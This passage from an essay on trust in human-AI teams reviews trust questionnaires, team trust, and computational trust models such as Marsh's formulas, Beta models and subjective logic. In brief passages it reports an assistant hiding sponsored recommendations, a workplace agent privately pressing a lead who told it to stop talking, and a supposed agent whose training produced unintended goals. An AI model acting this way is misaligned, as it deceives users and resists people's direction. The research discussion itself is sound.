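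The evidence for many of the links is thin. Of the 29 links, 15 came from a single source and 5 from two. The other nine had at least three sources, but for seven of these the sources disagreed substantially about how strong the link was, and in a few cases about its direction. Razin and Feigh report these limits and call for repeated tests with large samples.

Even stronger links would not show that trust has several parts. Razin and Feigh drew the links from questionnaires that already divided trust into parts, so their analysis could not have found that trust is one thing. They also decided which terms meant the same thing. For example, they grouped fairness, honesty and integrity under structural trust, though they admit that it can be hard to decide whether honesty and loyalty belong to structural or affective trust. Another team might have grouped the terms differently and arrived at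 a different number of factors.

The questionnaires are also less independent than they look. Their designers borrowed questions from one another, and many relied on the account by Mayer and colleagues. Razin and Feigh note that a review of questionnaires about trust between people found similar main factors, and they suggest that people extend their habits of trusting one another to machines. But designers who start from theories of trust between people will tend to ask about the same qualities, regardless of how respondents think.

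Researchers from different fields now ask about similar things, often under different names. This overlap makes their results easier to compare. It also gives anyone designing a new questionnaire a good reason to include questions about norms and goals, since questions about capability alone can't show whether norms and goals matter.

### One kind of trust with several reasons

Mayer and colleagues have a good reply to the pluralists. Beliefs about several qualities can contribute to a single willingness, just as a buyer may judge a house by its price, size and location and still form one intention to buy it. Malle and Ullman say they measure perceived trustworthiness, so their results could be right about people's reasons for trust without showing that there is more than one kind of trust.

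Pluralists can answer that different reasons lead to different actions. A controller who thinks the ambulance agent is inaccurate will check its rankings, while one who thinks it hides its mistakes will check its reports. If trust were a single willingness, its strength should be enough to predict what a controller would do.

The model by Razin and Feigh gives this view a little support. After a correction for unpublished results, general trust had by far the strongest link to people's intention to use a system, at 0.63, but capability-based trust also had a direct link, at 0.33. Capability-based trust therefore seems to affect use in a way that general trust does not fully capture, though the 0.33 estimate rests on only three sources. Structural trust had a direct link of only 0.12, which may be zero.

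McGrath and colleagues provide evidence that both sides could use. In one of their stories, a virtual assistant recommends a phone plan with poor reception and too little data. In another, it lists sponsored plans first without saying so, and the customer pays more than necessary. Trust was much lower in both cases than with a good assistant, averaging 3.38 rather than 5.03 after the poor recommendation and 2.83 rather than 5.09 after the hidden sponsorship.

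They also tested a short version with only three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust. None of these mentions integrity, yet the hidden sponsorship still lowered the average from 5.30 to 2.92. Someone who thinks trust is one thing could say that people form one overall opinion of an assistant and express it in whatever words the questionnaire offers. A pluralist could reply that a developer can't tell from a score of 2.92 whether to improve the recommendations or disclose the sponsorship.

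The stories don't show which of these views is right, because the assistant with the hidden sponsors also gave bad advice. The customer had reason to doubt both its reliability and its honesty.

### A test that would separate the views

A better experiment would vary honesty without changing performance. Researchers could give different groups of controllers versions of the ambulance agent that are either accurate or inaccurate, and that either log their mistakes or omit them. At each level of accuracy, the honest and dishonest versions would have to produce equally good rankings. The controllers would then rate the agent and decide how to work with it on later calls.

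If people form only one opinion of the agent, inaccurate rankings and missing entries should lower the same ratings in the same proportions. If they form several, missing entries should lower ratings of sincerity much more than ratings of capability, and inaccurate rankings should do the reverse. Ullman and Malle's 2019 experiment gives some evidence that people form separate opinions about performance and moral qualities.

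To find out whether there are also several kinds of trust, the researchers would have to compare controllers who report equal general trust but for different reasons. If these controllers then made the same decisions, Mayer and colleagues would be right that several beliefs produce one willingness. If those who had seen inaccurate rankings checked the rankings, while those who had seen missing entries checked the log, a single level of trust would not explain what they did.

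The dispute about distrust needs a different test, one that varies the wording of the statements. Researchers could express each idea both positively and negatively, for example "The agent reports its mistakes" and "The agent hides its mistakes". If the positive statements still formed one factor and the negative statements another, regardless of topic, the separation of trust and distrust would be largely a product of wording. If the separation disappeared for most ideas but remained for statements about deliberate harm, the case for treating distrust as more than a lack of trust would be much stronger.

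## Trust as a property of the whole team

Researchers decide whether trust is one thing or several using questionnaires that record what one person thinks of one system. Some team researchers think this leaves out much of what matters when several people work with an AI agent. For example, two controllers may both trust the ambulance agent but disagree about which of them should check it. A third may distrust it only because a colleague she respects distrusts it.

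### Two criticisms of trust research

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US committee's report concerned mainly with military teams, starts from Lee and See's definition of trust but criticises the research that followed. The committee says researchers have paid too little attention to the organisation around an AI system, including how its members negotiate and change their goals. It also says they have studied trust mostly as a cause of reliance or compliance in risky situations. The committee would instead treat trust as a process that develops over many interactions and affects wider outcomes such as cooperation.

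Most research on trust in teams and automation assumes that everyone has the same goal, but goals can diverge when a situation changes quickly. The committee points out that people may distrust an AI system, even one that performs well, because it acts on information they do not have. Suppose the ambulance agent keeps a vehicle near a bridge because of a flood warning that Ana has not seen. She may think it is neglecting her callers, and knowing its success rate would not reassure her.

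For such cases, the committee wants researchers to study directability, which is a member's ability to influence the others and be influenced by them. If the agent explains why it is holding the vehicle back, Ana can understand its decision. If it also releases the vehicle when she tells it to, it is directable.

The second criticism applies more to how researchers have used Lee and See's theory than to the theory itself. The committee is right about the practice, since most of the articles that Benk and colleagues examined in detail measured trust only once.

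### When a person and an agent have different goals

Much of the committee's argument comes from a 2021 paper by Erin Chiou and John Lee (Lee also co-wrote the 2004 definition). They describe trust as developing between a person and an automated agent through repeated exchanges, with the outcome of each affecting the next. They analyse an exchange using what they call a situation structure, which lists the choices open to each party and shows how the outcome for each depends on what the other does.

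In an invented example, Ana manages the ambulances in the north of the city and the agent manages those in the south. Each has a spare ambulance and can either lend it to the other or keep it. The first number in each cell is the reduction in the north's average wait, in minutes, and the second is the south's. A negative number means a longer wait.

| | The agent lends | The agent keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
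| Ana lends | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Ana keeps | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

Ana's callers wait two minutes less if she keeps her ambulance, whatever the agent does. The agent's callers likewise do better if it keeps its own. But nobody gains if both keep their ambulances, while waits fall by four minutes across the city if both lend them.

If Ana faced this choice only once, she would have a reason to keep her ambulance even if she were sure the agent would lend its own. Over many shifts, lending makes sense if she trusts the agent to lend in return. She could test this by lending first, but her callers would wait two minutes longer on average if the agent kept its ambulance. Psychologists use the term "strain test" for a situation in which one party can help the other only by giving something up, and the National Academies report that passing such tests strengthens trust. Ana can't tell from the agent's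 18 correct rankings in 20 whether it will give anything up.

Chiou and Lee call this kind of problem cooperation, and distinguish it from coordination, where the parties only need to arrange their decisions. If two calls arrive together and Ana and the agent both want an ambulance to reach each caller, they only have to avoid choosing the same call. A fixed rule that Ana takes the northern call would be enough. Chiou and Lee argue that trust directly affects the outcome when cooperation is needed, whereas in coordination it benefits the later relationship more.

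Situation structures may also explain why better calibration does not always improve performance. If Ana and the agent would make the same errors on the same two calls in 20, callers fare the same whether she trusts herself or the agent. Chiou and Lee add that people may reasonably rely on automation that is worse than they are at a task, because this frees them for something more important. Ana might rank calls slightly better than the agent but save more lives by talking a caller through resuscitation.

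The agent's numbers in the table are based on the goal that Ana believes its developers gave it. If training had produced a different goal, she would be reasoning from the wrong table. The committee also acknowledges that Chiou and Lee's model covers only two parties, so it can't explain how distrust spreads through a larger group.

### Trust in a colleague, a pair and a team

Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, try to fill this gap. Their literature search returned 186 articles, but only four dealt with mutual trust or trust in a whole human-AI team. Two were experiments, and in both the researchers measured trust by asking individuals about a teammate or the team.

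In their framework, each member can trust individual colleagues, pairs of colleagues and the team as a whole. A member can have one of these kinds of trust without the others. For example, Ana may trust Ben with most tasks and the agent with most rankings, but not trust them to run a night shift together, because she knows that Ben follows whatever the agent recommends. Trust in the whole team can be either an individual's attitude ("I trust the team") or a perception that the members share ("We trust one another").

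Ulfert and colleagues further divide each case of trust into two beliefs, one about how trustworthy the other party is and one about the relationship. For example, Ben may think Ana is honest and skilled but believe that she does not trust him.

The number of beliefs grows quickly. Ana, Ben, Carla and the agent form six pairs and one team, and Ulfert and colleagues hold that members also judge pairs they don't belong to. Ana therefore has ten judgements to make: three about her teammates, six about pairs and one about the team. With two beliefs for each, she would have to answer at least 20 questions, and so would Ben and Carla. The framework also treats the agent as a trustor. A researcher would have to choose which of these beliefs to measure, and the framework offers little guidance.

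A sceptic could object that these beliefs all belong to individuals, so there is no need to speak of the team's trust. Ulfert and colleagues could accept much of this, since they build team trust out of members' beliefs. Their claim that trust exists at the team level is useful only if team trust helps predict something that Ana's attitude to the agent does not. They present propositions rather than data, and they do not cover how trust changes after a team has formed.

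They also ask, but do not test, whether one team member's trust in an AI agent affects another's. For example, a doctor might trust the agent less because a nurse does not trust it. The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis that found reputation to be an important influence on trust in AI, which gives some reason to expect this effect. If colleagues do influence one another, three controllers who say they trust the agent may provide little more evidence about the agent than one.

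### What an average hides

Suppose three controllers on the day shift each rate their trust in the agent at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while three on the night shift rate it at 1, 4 and 7. Both shifts have a mean score of 4, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0 for the day shift and 3 for the night shift.

In *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush argue that researchers need to consider both the mean and the spread of trust in a team. They cite research on human teams in which a wide spread of trust was linked to worse performance. The day shift can probably agree on how closely to check the agent, but on the night shift, one controller may want to reject a recommendation that another would accept without question.

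Disagreement can also be useful, since the controller who gave a 1 may have noticed an error that the others missed. Nols and colleagues suggest that the effect of disagreement depends on psychological safety, the shared belief that members can speak up without the team embarrassing or punishing them. If the doubtful controller explains what she saw, the others can check it. If she keeps quiet, the shift has the disadvantages of disagreement without the extra information. This is plausible, but their evidence comes only from teams without an AI member.

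Some researchers argue that a team has a shared attitude only if its members agree closely enough. By that standard, the night shift has no team trust to measure, and its moderate mean of 4 describes only one of its members.

The mean and the spread together still don't show who gave which rating. If the night shift's leader gave the 7, the team will probably follow the agent more often than if she gave the 1. The two ratings may also come from controllers who handle different kinds of call, in which case a supervisor who pressed them to agree could make their trust less accurate.

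### How an AI member affects the people around it

An AI agent may also change how people treat one another, and researchers will miss this if they only ask about trust in the agent. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, in which Nia Nixon and colleagues looked for such changes. Thirty-three small groups of students each had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send a rescue team to a climber stranded in a storm. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers had told to behave as a peer.

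The AI agent contributed most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in those groups also took up one another's ideas less.

| Average for students | Groups with an AI member | All-student groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far they picked up on others' messages | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| How far others picked up on theirs | 0.068 | 0.099 |
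| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant. Students with an AI teammate also felt less strongly that everyone had an equal voice. The more an agent dominated the conversation, the less valued the students in its group felt (r = −0.52), though this correlation is based on only 16 groups. The gap did not widen during the discussion, so it seems to have existed from the start.

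Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference between the groups could come from the number of people rather than from the agent. A student in a group with an AI agent had one fellow student to respond to, while a student in an all-human group had two. Adding groups of two students with no AI member would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also measured communication, belonging and status, but not trust. The students may have trusted each other as much as ever. But they could have trusted the agent completely while listening less to each other, and a questionnaire about the agent would have made such a group look successful.

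*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports related effects from two randomised experiments. Exposure to AI changed people's shared language, what they paid attention to and how cohesive their groups were. The effects appeared across different tasks and with AI of different quality, which makes it less likely that Nixon and colleagues' results came only from using a lightweight, overly talkative model.

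### An AI agent in workplace teams

Student groups that meet for 18 minutes have no shared history and little at stake. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that joined more than 20 existing teams at the large technology company where the researchers work. Each team had its own copy of the agent with its own memory. The agent could read the team's chats and documents, report software bugs, schedule meetings and message people privately, often without being asked. It gave more than 11,000 responses over five months. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, deliberately including both enthusiasts and critics.

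One participant described a "bystander effect". When someone asked for help in the group chat and the agent responded, colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem and stayed silent. The person who had asked might then get no useful help. Colleagues could make this mistake without having a high opinion of the agent.

Some teams moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to channels the agent could not read. One participant suspected that the whole team had been using its chat less since the agent arrived. Distrust of the agent can therefore make colleagues share less with the rest of the team, even if they trust each other.

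The same kind of behavior from an agent could win over one team and alarm another. When an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such criticism be made in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group. On another team, the agent privately objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke, which "freaked" out a colleague of the person who had made the joke.

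Many participants thought the agent should earn its independence as a junior employee does, by doing easy tasks well before taking on harder ones. One team gave it only low-stakes work within its own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. But the agent's success at one task was a poor guide to how it would do at the next, because it could be excellent at finding bugs and terrible at social norms. One participant said people rarely show this combination.

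Qadri and colleagues also report that people were less tolerant of the agent's failures if they felt they had no say over it. One participant felt that it had been "thrust upon us". This supports the National Academies' first criticism, since two people could see the same errors and judge the agent differently because of how their managers had introduced it.

The interviews show that these things can happen but not how often. The researchers did not score anyone's trust or compare the teams with similar ones that had no agent. The agent's developers co-authored the paper, though they played no part in the interviews and saw only the findings and anonymous quotations.

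### What researchers have studied under the name of teams

Most experiments on human-AI teams are very different from these workplaces. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Nathan Hughes and Ibrahim Habli classified 54 studies from 53 papers by how the members depended on each other, divided their roles, shared leadership and communicated. In 34 of the studies, the team was one person and one AI agent. Five types of team accounted for 42 of the 54 studies.

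| Type | Studies | How the members work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI agent advises one person, who makes the final decision |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely together |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI agent need each other to finish the task, and one of them leads |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI agent have the same role and share the lead |
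| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role and share the lead |

In one study of the first type, an AI agent suggested what was in a photograph and a person chose the final label. In a study of the fourth type, a person and an AI agent passed a ball to each other in the video game *Rocket League*. A finding about how players share the lead would be hard to apply to someone labelling photographs. Trust may also differ, since the player has to expect a pass at the right moment, while the person labelling the photograph can take her time and ignore the advice.

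In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full to check what the studies had observed. Of these, 27 concerned one person with an AI system and 23 concerned teams of several people. Fourteen of the 27 one-person papers and 20 of the 23 team papers described their outcomes with team-level terms such as "team performance" or "coordination".

In one medical experiment, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, physicians and nurses worked in four-person teams with an AI agent in a simulated intensive care unit. Both are relevant to doctors who use AI, but only the second provides evidence about how clinicians coordinate with one another. Combining their results in a review of teamwork would therefore mix two different subjects.

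Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Who sees the ambulance agent's output could change what trust involves. If a recommendation appears only on Ana's screen, Ben can't warn her that it is wrong. If it appears on everyone's screen, the team can discuss it. If a manager also sees each time Ana overrules it, she may follow advice she doubts to avoid having to explain herself.

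These counts do not show how common each kind of study is, because Shi and colleagues chose papers likely to expose such differences. Their coders also found the papers hard to classify. One pair put only 9 of 16 papers in the same category of human arrangement before settling their disagreements. Their main recommendation is still sound. Researchers should state whether they are measuring trust in the AI, in another person, in the mixed team or in the organisation that uses the AI.

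### Whether "team" is only a metaphor

Some of these systems may not belong to a team. Hughes and Habli point out that researchers based their idea of a human-AI team on teams of people, and they compare this to describing a car or a calculator in the same terms. Definitions often require the AI to have capabilities that the humans lack and to act as a teammate. Applying those conditions strictly would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46 per cent). Eighteen involve assistants that are hard to distinguish from tools, and in the other seven the AI agent has the same role as the people.

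The word "teammate" also has practical effects. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist interviewed for Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, warns that employees may resist the label or feel devalued by their organisation. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI system as either a tool or a teammate, and report that team cohesion depends on whether people perceive it as a tool or a teammate. Employers therefore can't assume that calling an agent a teammate will make people see it as one, or that they will like it if they do.

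Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, accept that AI has no consciousness or human-like intentions, but argue that it can still shape a group's decisions and contribute to shared results, so the idea of a team member needs rethinking. Qadri and colleagues reject both "tool" and "team member" as labels. An agent that assigns tasks and starts conversations does more than a tool, but it feels no shame and has no reputation to protect, and teams rely on both to hold people accountable. They suggest treating it as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor".

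A paper by ten researchers, summarised in RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, offers a more useful reply by separating three questions: what the system does, what role people should allow it to have, and how they experience it. The ambulance agent could do work that a colleague used to do, and Carla could think of it as a colleague, while the ambulance service remained responsible for every decision. Calling the agent a teammate because of what it does or how Carla experiences it would not settle who is to blame when a caller dies.

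The objection is strongest where there is only one person. If Ana worked alone with the agent, "team trust" would mean little more than her view of the agent and any estimate the agent makes of her. But Ana, Ben and Carla are a team even if the agent is only a tool. On a shared shift, Ben and Carla might follow every recommendation because they know that Ana checks them all. If Ana then stopped checking because her colleagues seemed so confident, all three would wrongly believe that someone was still checking.

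## Trust as a number that a program can compute

The ambulance service could write a program to decide which recommendations need a check, so that Ana, Ben and Carla don't each assume that a colleague is checking. The program would need a rule for making this decision from quantities it can store, such as how often the agent has been right, because it can't use Ana's feeling that the agent is dependable.

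Computer scientists formalise trust mainly because software can act only on what its programmers have found a way to represent. Formulas can also help people who study trust, because an error is easier to find in an equation than in a definition in words. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, chose simple equations partly for this reason, preferring to be "obviously wrong rather than imprecise".

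Programs compute two quantities that are both called trust. One is how far a trustee's record justifies relying on the trustee. The other is how much a particular person trusts the trustee, whether or not the record justifies that trust.

### How much trust there is and how much a situation needs

Marsh designed his formulas for software agents that have to decide whether to work with one another. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains this kind of model as a comparison between how much trust you have in a situation and how much you need. Marsh's formulas give a number for each, and the agent cooperates if it has more trust than it needs.

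The amount of trust that a trustor has in a trustee y in a situation α is

T(y, α) = U(α) × I(α) × T̂(y)

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U(α) | Utility, or what the trustor stands to gain | −1 to +1 |
| I(α) | How important the situation is to the trustor | 0 to 1 |
| T̂(y) | General trust in y, which the trustor estimates from similar situations in the past | −1 to just under +1 |

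On Marsh's scale, general trust of −1 means complete distrust. He excludes +1, which would mean blind trust, because someone who trusts blindly has stopped considering the trustee, and he does not count that as trust. Nguyen, who defines trust as an unquestioning attitude, would say that trust begins when someone stops considering the trustee.

The amount of trust that the situation needs is the cooperation threshold:

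Threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + T̂(y)) × I(α)

Suppose Ana puts the utility of the ambulance agent's help at 0.8, the importance of the call at 0.9 and her general trust in the agent at 0.7. Her trust in this situation is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.50. If she puts the risk at 0.6 and the agent's competence at 0.9, the threshold for following the agent is 0.6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) × 0.9, or 0.34. Her trust is above the threshold, so she follows the agent.

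Marsh tested both formulas with extreme values and reported where they fail. The worst results come from distrust. Suppose Ana thinks the agent incompetent (0.2) and distrusts it (−0.7), with the other values unchanged. Her trust in the situation falls to −0.50, but the threshold falls further, to −1.08, because the sum in its denominator is now negative. Her trust is still above the threshold, so by this rule she should follow an agent that she considers incompetent and untrustworthy. If her distrust cancelled out the agent's competence, the program would have to divide by zero.

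Marsh calls such results nonsensical and suggests returning to an earlier version of his formula, which leaves general trust out of the threshold. In this example, that version gives a threshold of 2.7, which no amount of trust can reach.

Another problem with using the two formulas together is that importance multiplies both the trust and the threshold, so it cancels out whenever it is above zero. Marsh intended an agent to need more trust in more important situations, but trust and the threshold rise in the same proportion. Ana's decision would therefore be the same for a sprained ankle and a train crash unless she also changed her estimates of utility, risk or competence. Importance does affect the decision in Marsh's other threshold, for urgent tasks, because he divides by it there.

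A theorist who wrote only that trust depends on importance, risk and competence could have missed this mistake. In that respect the formalism worked as Marsh intended, since anyone can find the mistake with a little algebra.

Explaining where a value such as 0.7 comes from is harder. Marsh makes it depend on the trustor's disposition. An optimist uses the highest trust she has had in the trustee in similar situations, a pessimist uses the lowest, and a realist uses the mean. If Ana's past values were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 and nothing else in the first example changed, she would follow the agent as an optimist (0.65 against a threshold of 0.30) but not as a pessimist (0.14 against 0.49).

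Marsh also admits that people may mean different things by the same value. If Ana tells Ben that she trusts the agent 50 per cent, she may mean an average amount, and he may take it as high praise. Marsh considers naming ranges of values, so that anything from 0.75 to 0.9 would be "high trust", but people can also disagree about what "high" means.

### Counting successes

Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* considers artificial agents that deal only with one another, such as programs that buy and sell goods in an online market. A program that needs a partner divides a candidate's successes at similar tasks by its attempts. For the ambulance agent, the ratio is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90. The program treats the candidate as trustworthy only if the ratio is above a threshold.

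A designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can set it from the whole group's average performance. Taddeo requires the threshold to be higher than a minimum that depends on the risk and advantage to the trustor of doing the task alone. For example, if Ana ranked 16 out of 20 calls correctly without help, she would have no reason to accept an agent with a ratio below 0.8 unless it saved her time she could put to better use.

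Taddeo does not identify trust with this ratio. A high ratio makes an agent trustworthy, and trust is what makes dealing with it cheaper, because the trustor can leave the task to it and stop supervising. She measures the level of trust by the share of the trustor's resources, x, that the trustor still has to spend:

y = (1 − 2x)³

A trustor that spends nothing has full trust (1), one that spends half of its resources has neither trust nor distrust (0), and one that spends everything has complete distrust (−1). If Ana spent a tenth of her resources on checking the agent, the level would be 0.51. If she spent four fifths, it would be −0.22, even if she thought well of the agent and checked it only because her employer told her to. Taddeo uses a cube to allow for other influences, such as how dangerous the surroundings are, but other odd powers would also work. The level depends on which power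 is chosen. With a power of five, the same tenth gives 0.33 instead of 0.51.

Taddeo has a good reason to begin with artificial agents, since their designers know which criteria the agents use. When she extends her account to people, she drops the ratio. In one example, a careful customer trusts a bank because she has read reviews of it and it has always paid her bills. Another customer picked his bank at random and trusts it because he doesn't want to think about bills. Taddeo's general definition covers both, but it no longer specifies how a trustor assesses trustworthiness, so a program could not compute anything from it.

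The philosopher Alberto Giubilini, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, asks why anyone should call the ratio a measure of trust. He often trusts people on a gut feeling, without calculating anything. A climber could calculate whether a rope will hold him, but not whether a companion will be willing to make the effort to pull him up.

The first part of this objection is weak. A physicist can use equations to predict where a tennis player has to run to reach a ball, even though the player doesn't solve them. The point about willingness is better. A climber who has seen his companion help on 18 of 20 occasions has some evidence that she is willing, but the record doesn't show why she failed to help on the other two.

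### Adding what someone believed beforehand

The success ratio is a poor guide when the record is short. An agent that has ranked its only call correctly has a ratio of 1.00, higher than the 0.90 of an agent that has ranked 180 out of 200 correctly. Many computer scientists therefore use the Beta model, in which a program starts with an initial estimate and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

The model assumes that the agent has a fixed but unknown probability, p, of being right. A Beta distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each value of p is, and two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Its height at p is proportional to

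p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). To update the curve, the program adds the number of correct recommendations to α and the number of errors to β.

The starting values are called the prior. With Beta(1, 1), every value of p is equally plausible at first. After 18 correct recommendations and 2 errors, the distribution becomes Beta(19, 3), which has a mean of 19/22, or about 0.86. Someone with bad experiences of similar systems might start from Beta(2, 8), as if she had already seen two correct recommendations and eight errors. The same 20 recommendations change her prior to Beta(20, 10), which has a mean of 20/30, or about 0.67.

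Suppose Ana uses the first prior and Ben the second, and each has a program that passes on the agent's recommendations unchecked if the mean is above 0.8. Ana's program delegates to the agent and Ben's does not, although both use the same evidence, formula and threshold. The programs would also make different decisions if both used Ana's prior but Ben set his threshold at 0.9.

In practice, Ana checks every recommendation and Ben follows them all, so each does the opposite of what the program would do. The program can calculate which action would be consistent with a given opinion and threshold, but not whether anyone has that opinion or acts on it.

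More evidence reduces the influence of the prior. If the agent continued to be right nine times in ten, Ben's mean would reach 0.8 after 60 calls and would be only 0.03 below Ana's after 200. But more evidence does not change the threshold, so a controller who requires 0.95 will never delegate to an agent that is right nine times in ten.

A long record also makes the estimate slow to adjust when the agent changes. Suppose a faulty update after 200 calls reduces the agent's success rate from 90 to 60 per cent, and the agent gets 12 of the next 20 calls right. Ana's mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.87, because the program gives old and new calls equal weight. The agent's success rate is now well below her threshold, but her program keeps delegating to it. Programmers can give older evidence less weight, but they then have to decide how quickly that weight should fall.

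### Recording how much is unknown

A mean of 0.5 can describe very different states of knowledge. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013) compares the chance that a fair coin will land on heads with the chance of life on a planet in another solar system. Someone might put both at 0.5 while knowing a great deal about the coin and almost nothing about the planet. Jøsang's earlier paper, *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, proposed a way to represent this difference with a set of numbers he called an opinion.

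An opinion about whether the agent will be right consists of belief (b), disbelief (d), uncertainty (u) and a base rate (a), which is the probability that someone would assign without any evidence. The first three always add up to 1. With r correct recommendations and s errors, they are

b = r ÷ (r + s + W)

d = s ÷ (r + s + W)

u = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W is the weight of the prior, which Jøsang normally sets to 2. After 18 correct recommendations and 2 errors, belief is 18/22, or 0.82, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 2/22, or 0.09. To get a single number, a program can compute b + a × u, which adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief. With a base rate a of one half, this gives 0.86 again, because the opinion is another way of writing the same Beta distribution.

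| | 18 right, 2 wrong | 180 right, 20 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean from a Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Mean from a Beta(2, 8) prior | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Belief | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Disbelief | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Unlike a single questionnaire score, these numbers distinguish distrust from having no view. A controller who has never seen the agent at work has an uncertainty of 1, while one who has watched it fail repeatedly has high disbelief and low uncertainty.

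Belief and disbelief can't both be above one half, because they are shares of the same total. So if Scharowski and colleagues are right that someone can have both high trust and high distrust in a system at once, Jøsang's three numbers can't describe that person's attitude.

Jøsang allows two people to hold different base rates, but with a prior weight of 2 the difference hardly matters after 20 calls. Even a controller with a base rate of zero would get 0.82, above the threshold of 0.8. To represent Ben's prior, the program needs a base rate of 0.2 and a weight of 10. Ben then has a belief of 0.60, a disbelief of 0.07 and an uncertainty of 0.33, compared with an uncertainty of 0.09 for Ana. "Uncertainty" therefore depends partly on how much weight someone gives to her initial opinion, although the term sounds as if it describes only the evidence.

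### When both errors are cardiac arrests

None of these results depends on which calls the agent got wrong. If 4 of the 20 calls were cardiac arrests and the agent's only errors were ranking two of them too low, the ratio would still be 0.90 and the mean from Ana's prior would still be 0.86. Her program would forward the agent's next recommendation about a cardiac arrest without a check. It would compute the same numbers if both errors had been harmless ones about sprained ankles.

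A programmer could keep a separate record for each kind of call. With Ana's prior, the mean would be 3/6, or 0.50, for cardiac arrests and 17/18, or 0.94, for the other calls, so the program would hold back only the recommendations about cardiac arrests. This is an improvement, but somebody has to know in advance to separate cardiac arrests from other calls. Each record also covers fewer cases, which raises the uncertainty. With only four cardiac arrests, the uncertainty about them is 0.33.

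Another solution is to leave the number alone and raise the threshold for dangerous calls. People who favour formulas can fairly say that a success rate is only meant to measure how often the agent errs, not how much harm the errors do. Marsh includes risk in his threshold for this reason. But a person must then judge how many sprained ankles are as bad as one cardiac arrest, which can't be worked out from the agent's record.

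### What a probability leaves out

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to reducing trust to a number of this kind. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that calling a decision to accept a risk "trust" added nothing to the calculation. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but they argue that trust also includes the beliefs from which someone derives the probability, such as beliefs about whether the trustee is able and willing to do the task and will not give up.

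In one of their examples, a father worries about a boy who will accompany his daughter. He asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals, not for the probability that the boy will assault her. Someone with only a probability would not know why the boy's honesty matters and the colour of his car does not, or which new facts should change the estimate.

Castelfranchi and Falcone divide the overall estimate into factors inside and outside the trustee, and they offer a formula of their own:

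Degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each term is the strength of the trustor's belief, from 0 to 1. Opportunity concerns outside conditions, such as whether the trustee has what it needs. Willingness is itself the product of two beliefs, that the trustee intends to act and that it will persist.

Suppose the ambulance agent ranks every call correctly when it receives the caller's details, but the details fail to arrive for one call in ten. Its opportunity is 0.9, its ability is 1 and, if we set willingness to 1, the degree of trust is 0.90. A second agent always receives the details but misjudges one call in ten, which also gives 0.90. The ambulance service should repair the data connection in the first case and retrain or replace the agent in the second. A controller may also treat the two agents differently, because she can see when the details are missing but may not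 notice a misjudgement. Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that people with the same overall expectation can reasonably make different decisions, depending on how they formed it.

They add a limit on acceptable damage. A trustor may refuse to rely on someone because the worst outcome would be intolerable, however unlikely it is and however much she stands to gain. A controller could use such a limit to check every ranking that involves a cardiac arrest.

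The formalists have a good reply. Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote a formula themselves, so they object to throwing information away rather than to using numbers. A program can store opportunity, ability and willingness separately and multiply them only when it has to decide. At that point any trustor, human or artificial, has to reduce its reasons to a choice between relying and not relying. If the only question is whether to pass on the next recommendation, and the next 20 calls will resemble the last 20, the overall success rate may be all the program needs.

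The reply fails when conditions change or something needs repair, because the overall rate doesn't identify the cause. Multiplication can also give the wrong result, because Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the strengths of the beliefs are independent. If an agent lacked the details for one call in ten and couldn't have ranked one call in ten even with the details, the formula would give 0.81. But if these were the same calls, perhaps because confused callers are hard for everyone, the agent would be right nine times in ten.

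Formal accounts of trust don't have to represent it as a number. In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini use modal logic, a system of rules for reasoning about statements such as "Ana believes that the agent is able to do this". They write separate formulas for the trustor's expectations about the trustee's opportunity, skills, abilities and willingness. They also define comparative trust, which requires only an order. A program could record that Ana trusts the agent more with road accidents than with poisonings without anyone having to put a number on the difference.

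### Trust that an AI system will keep to a contract

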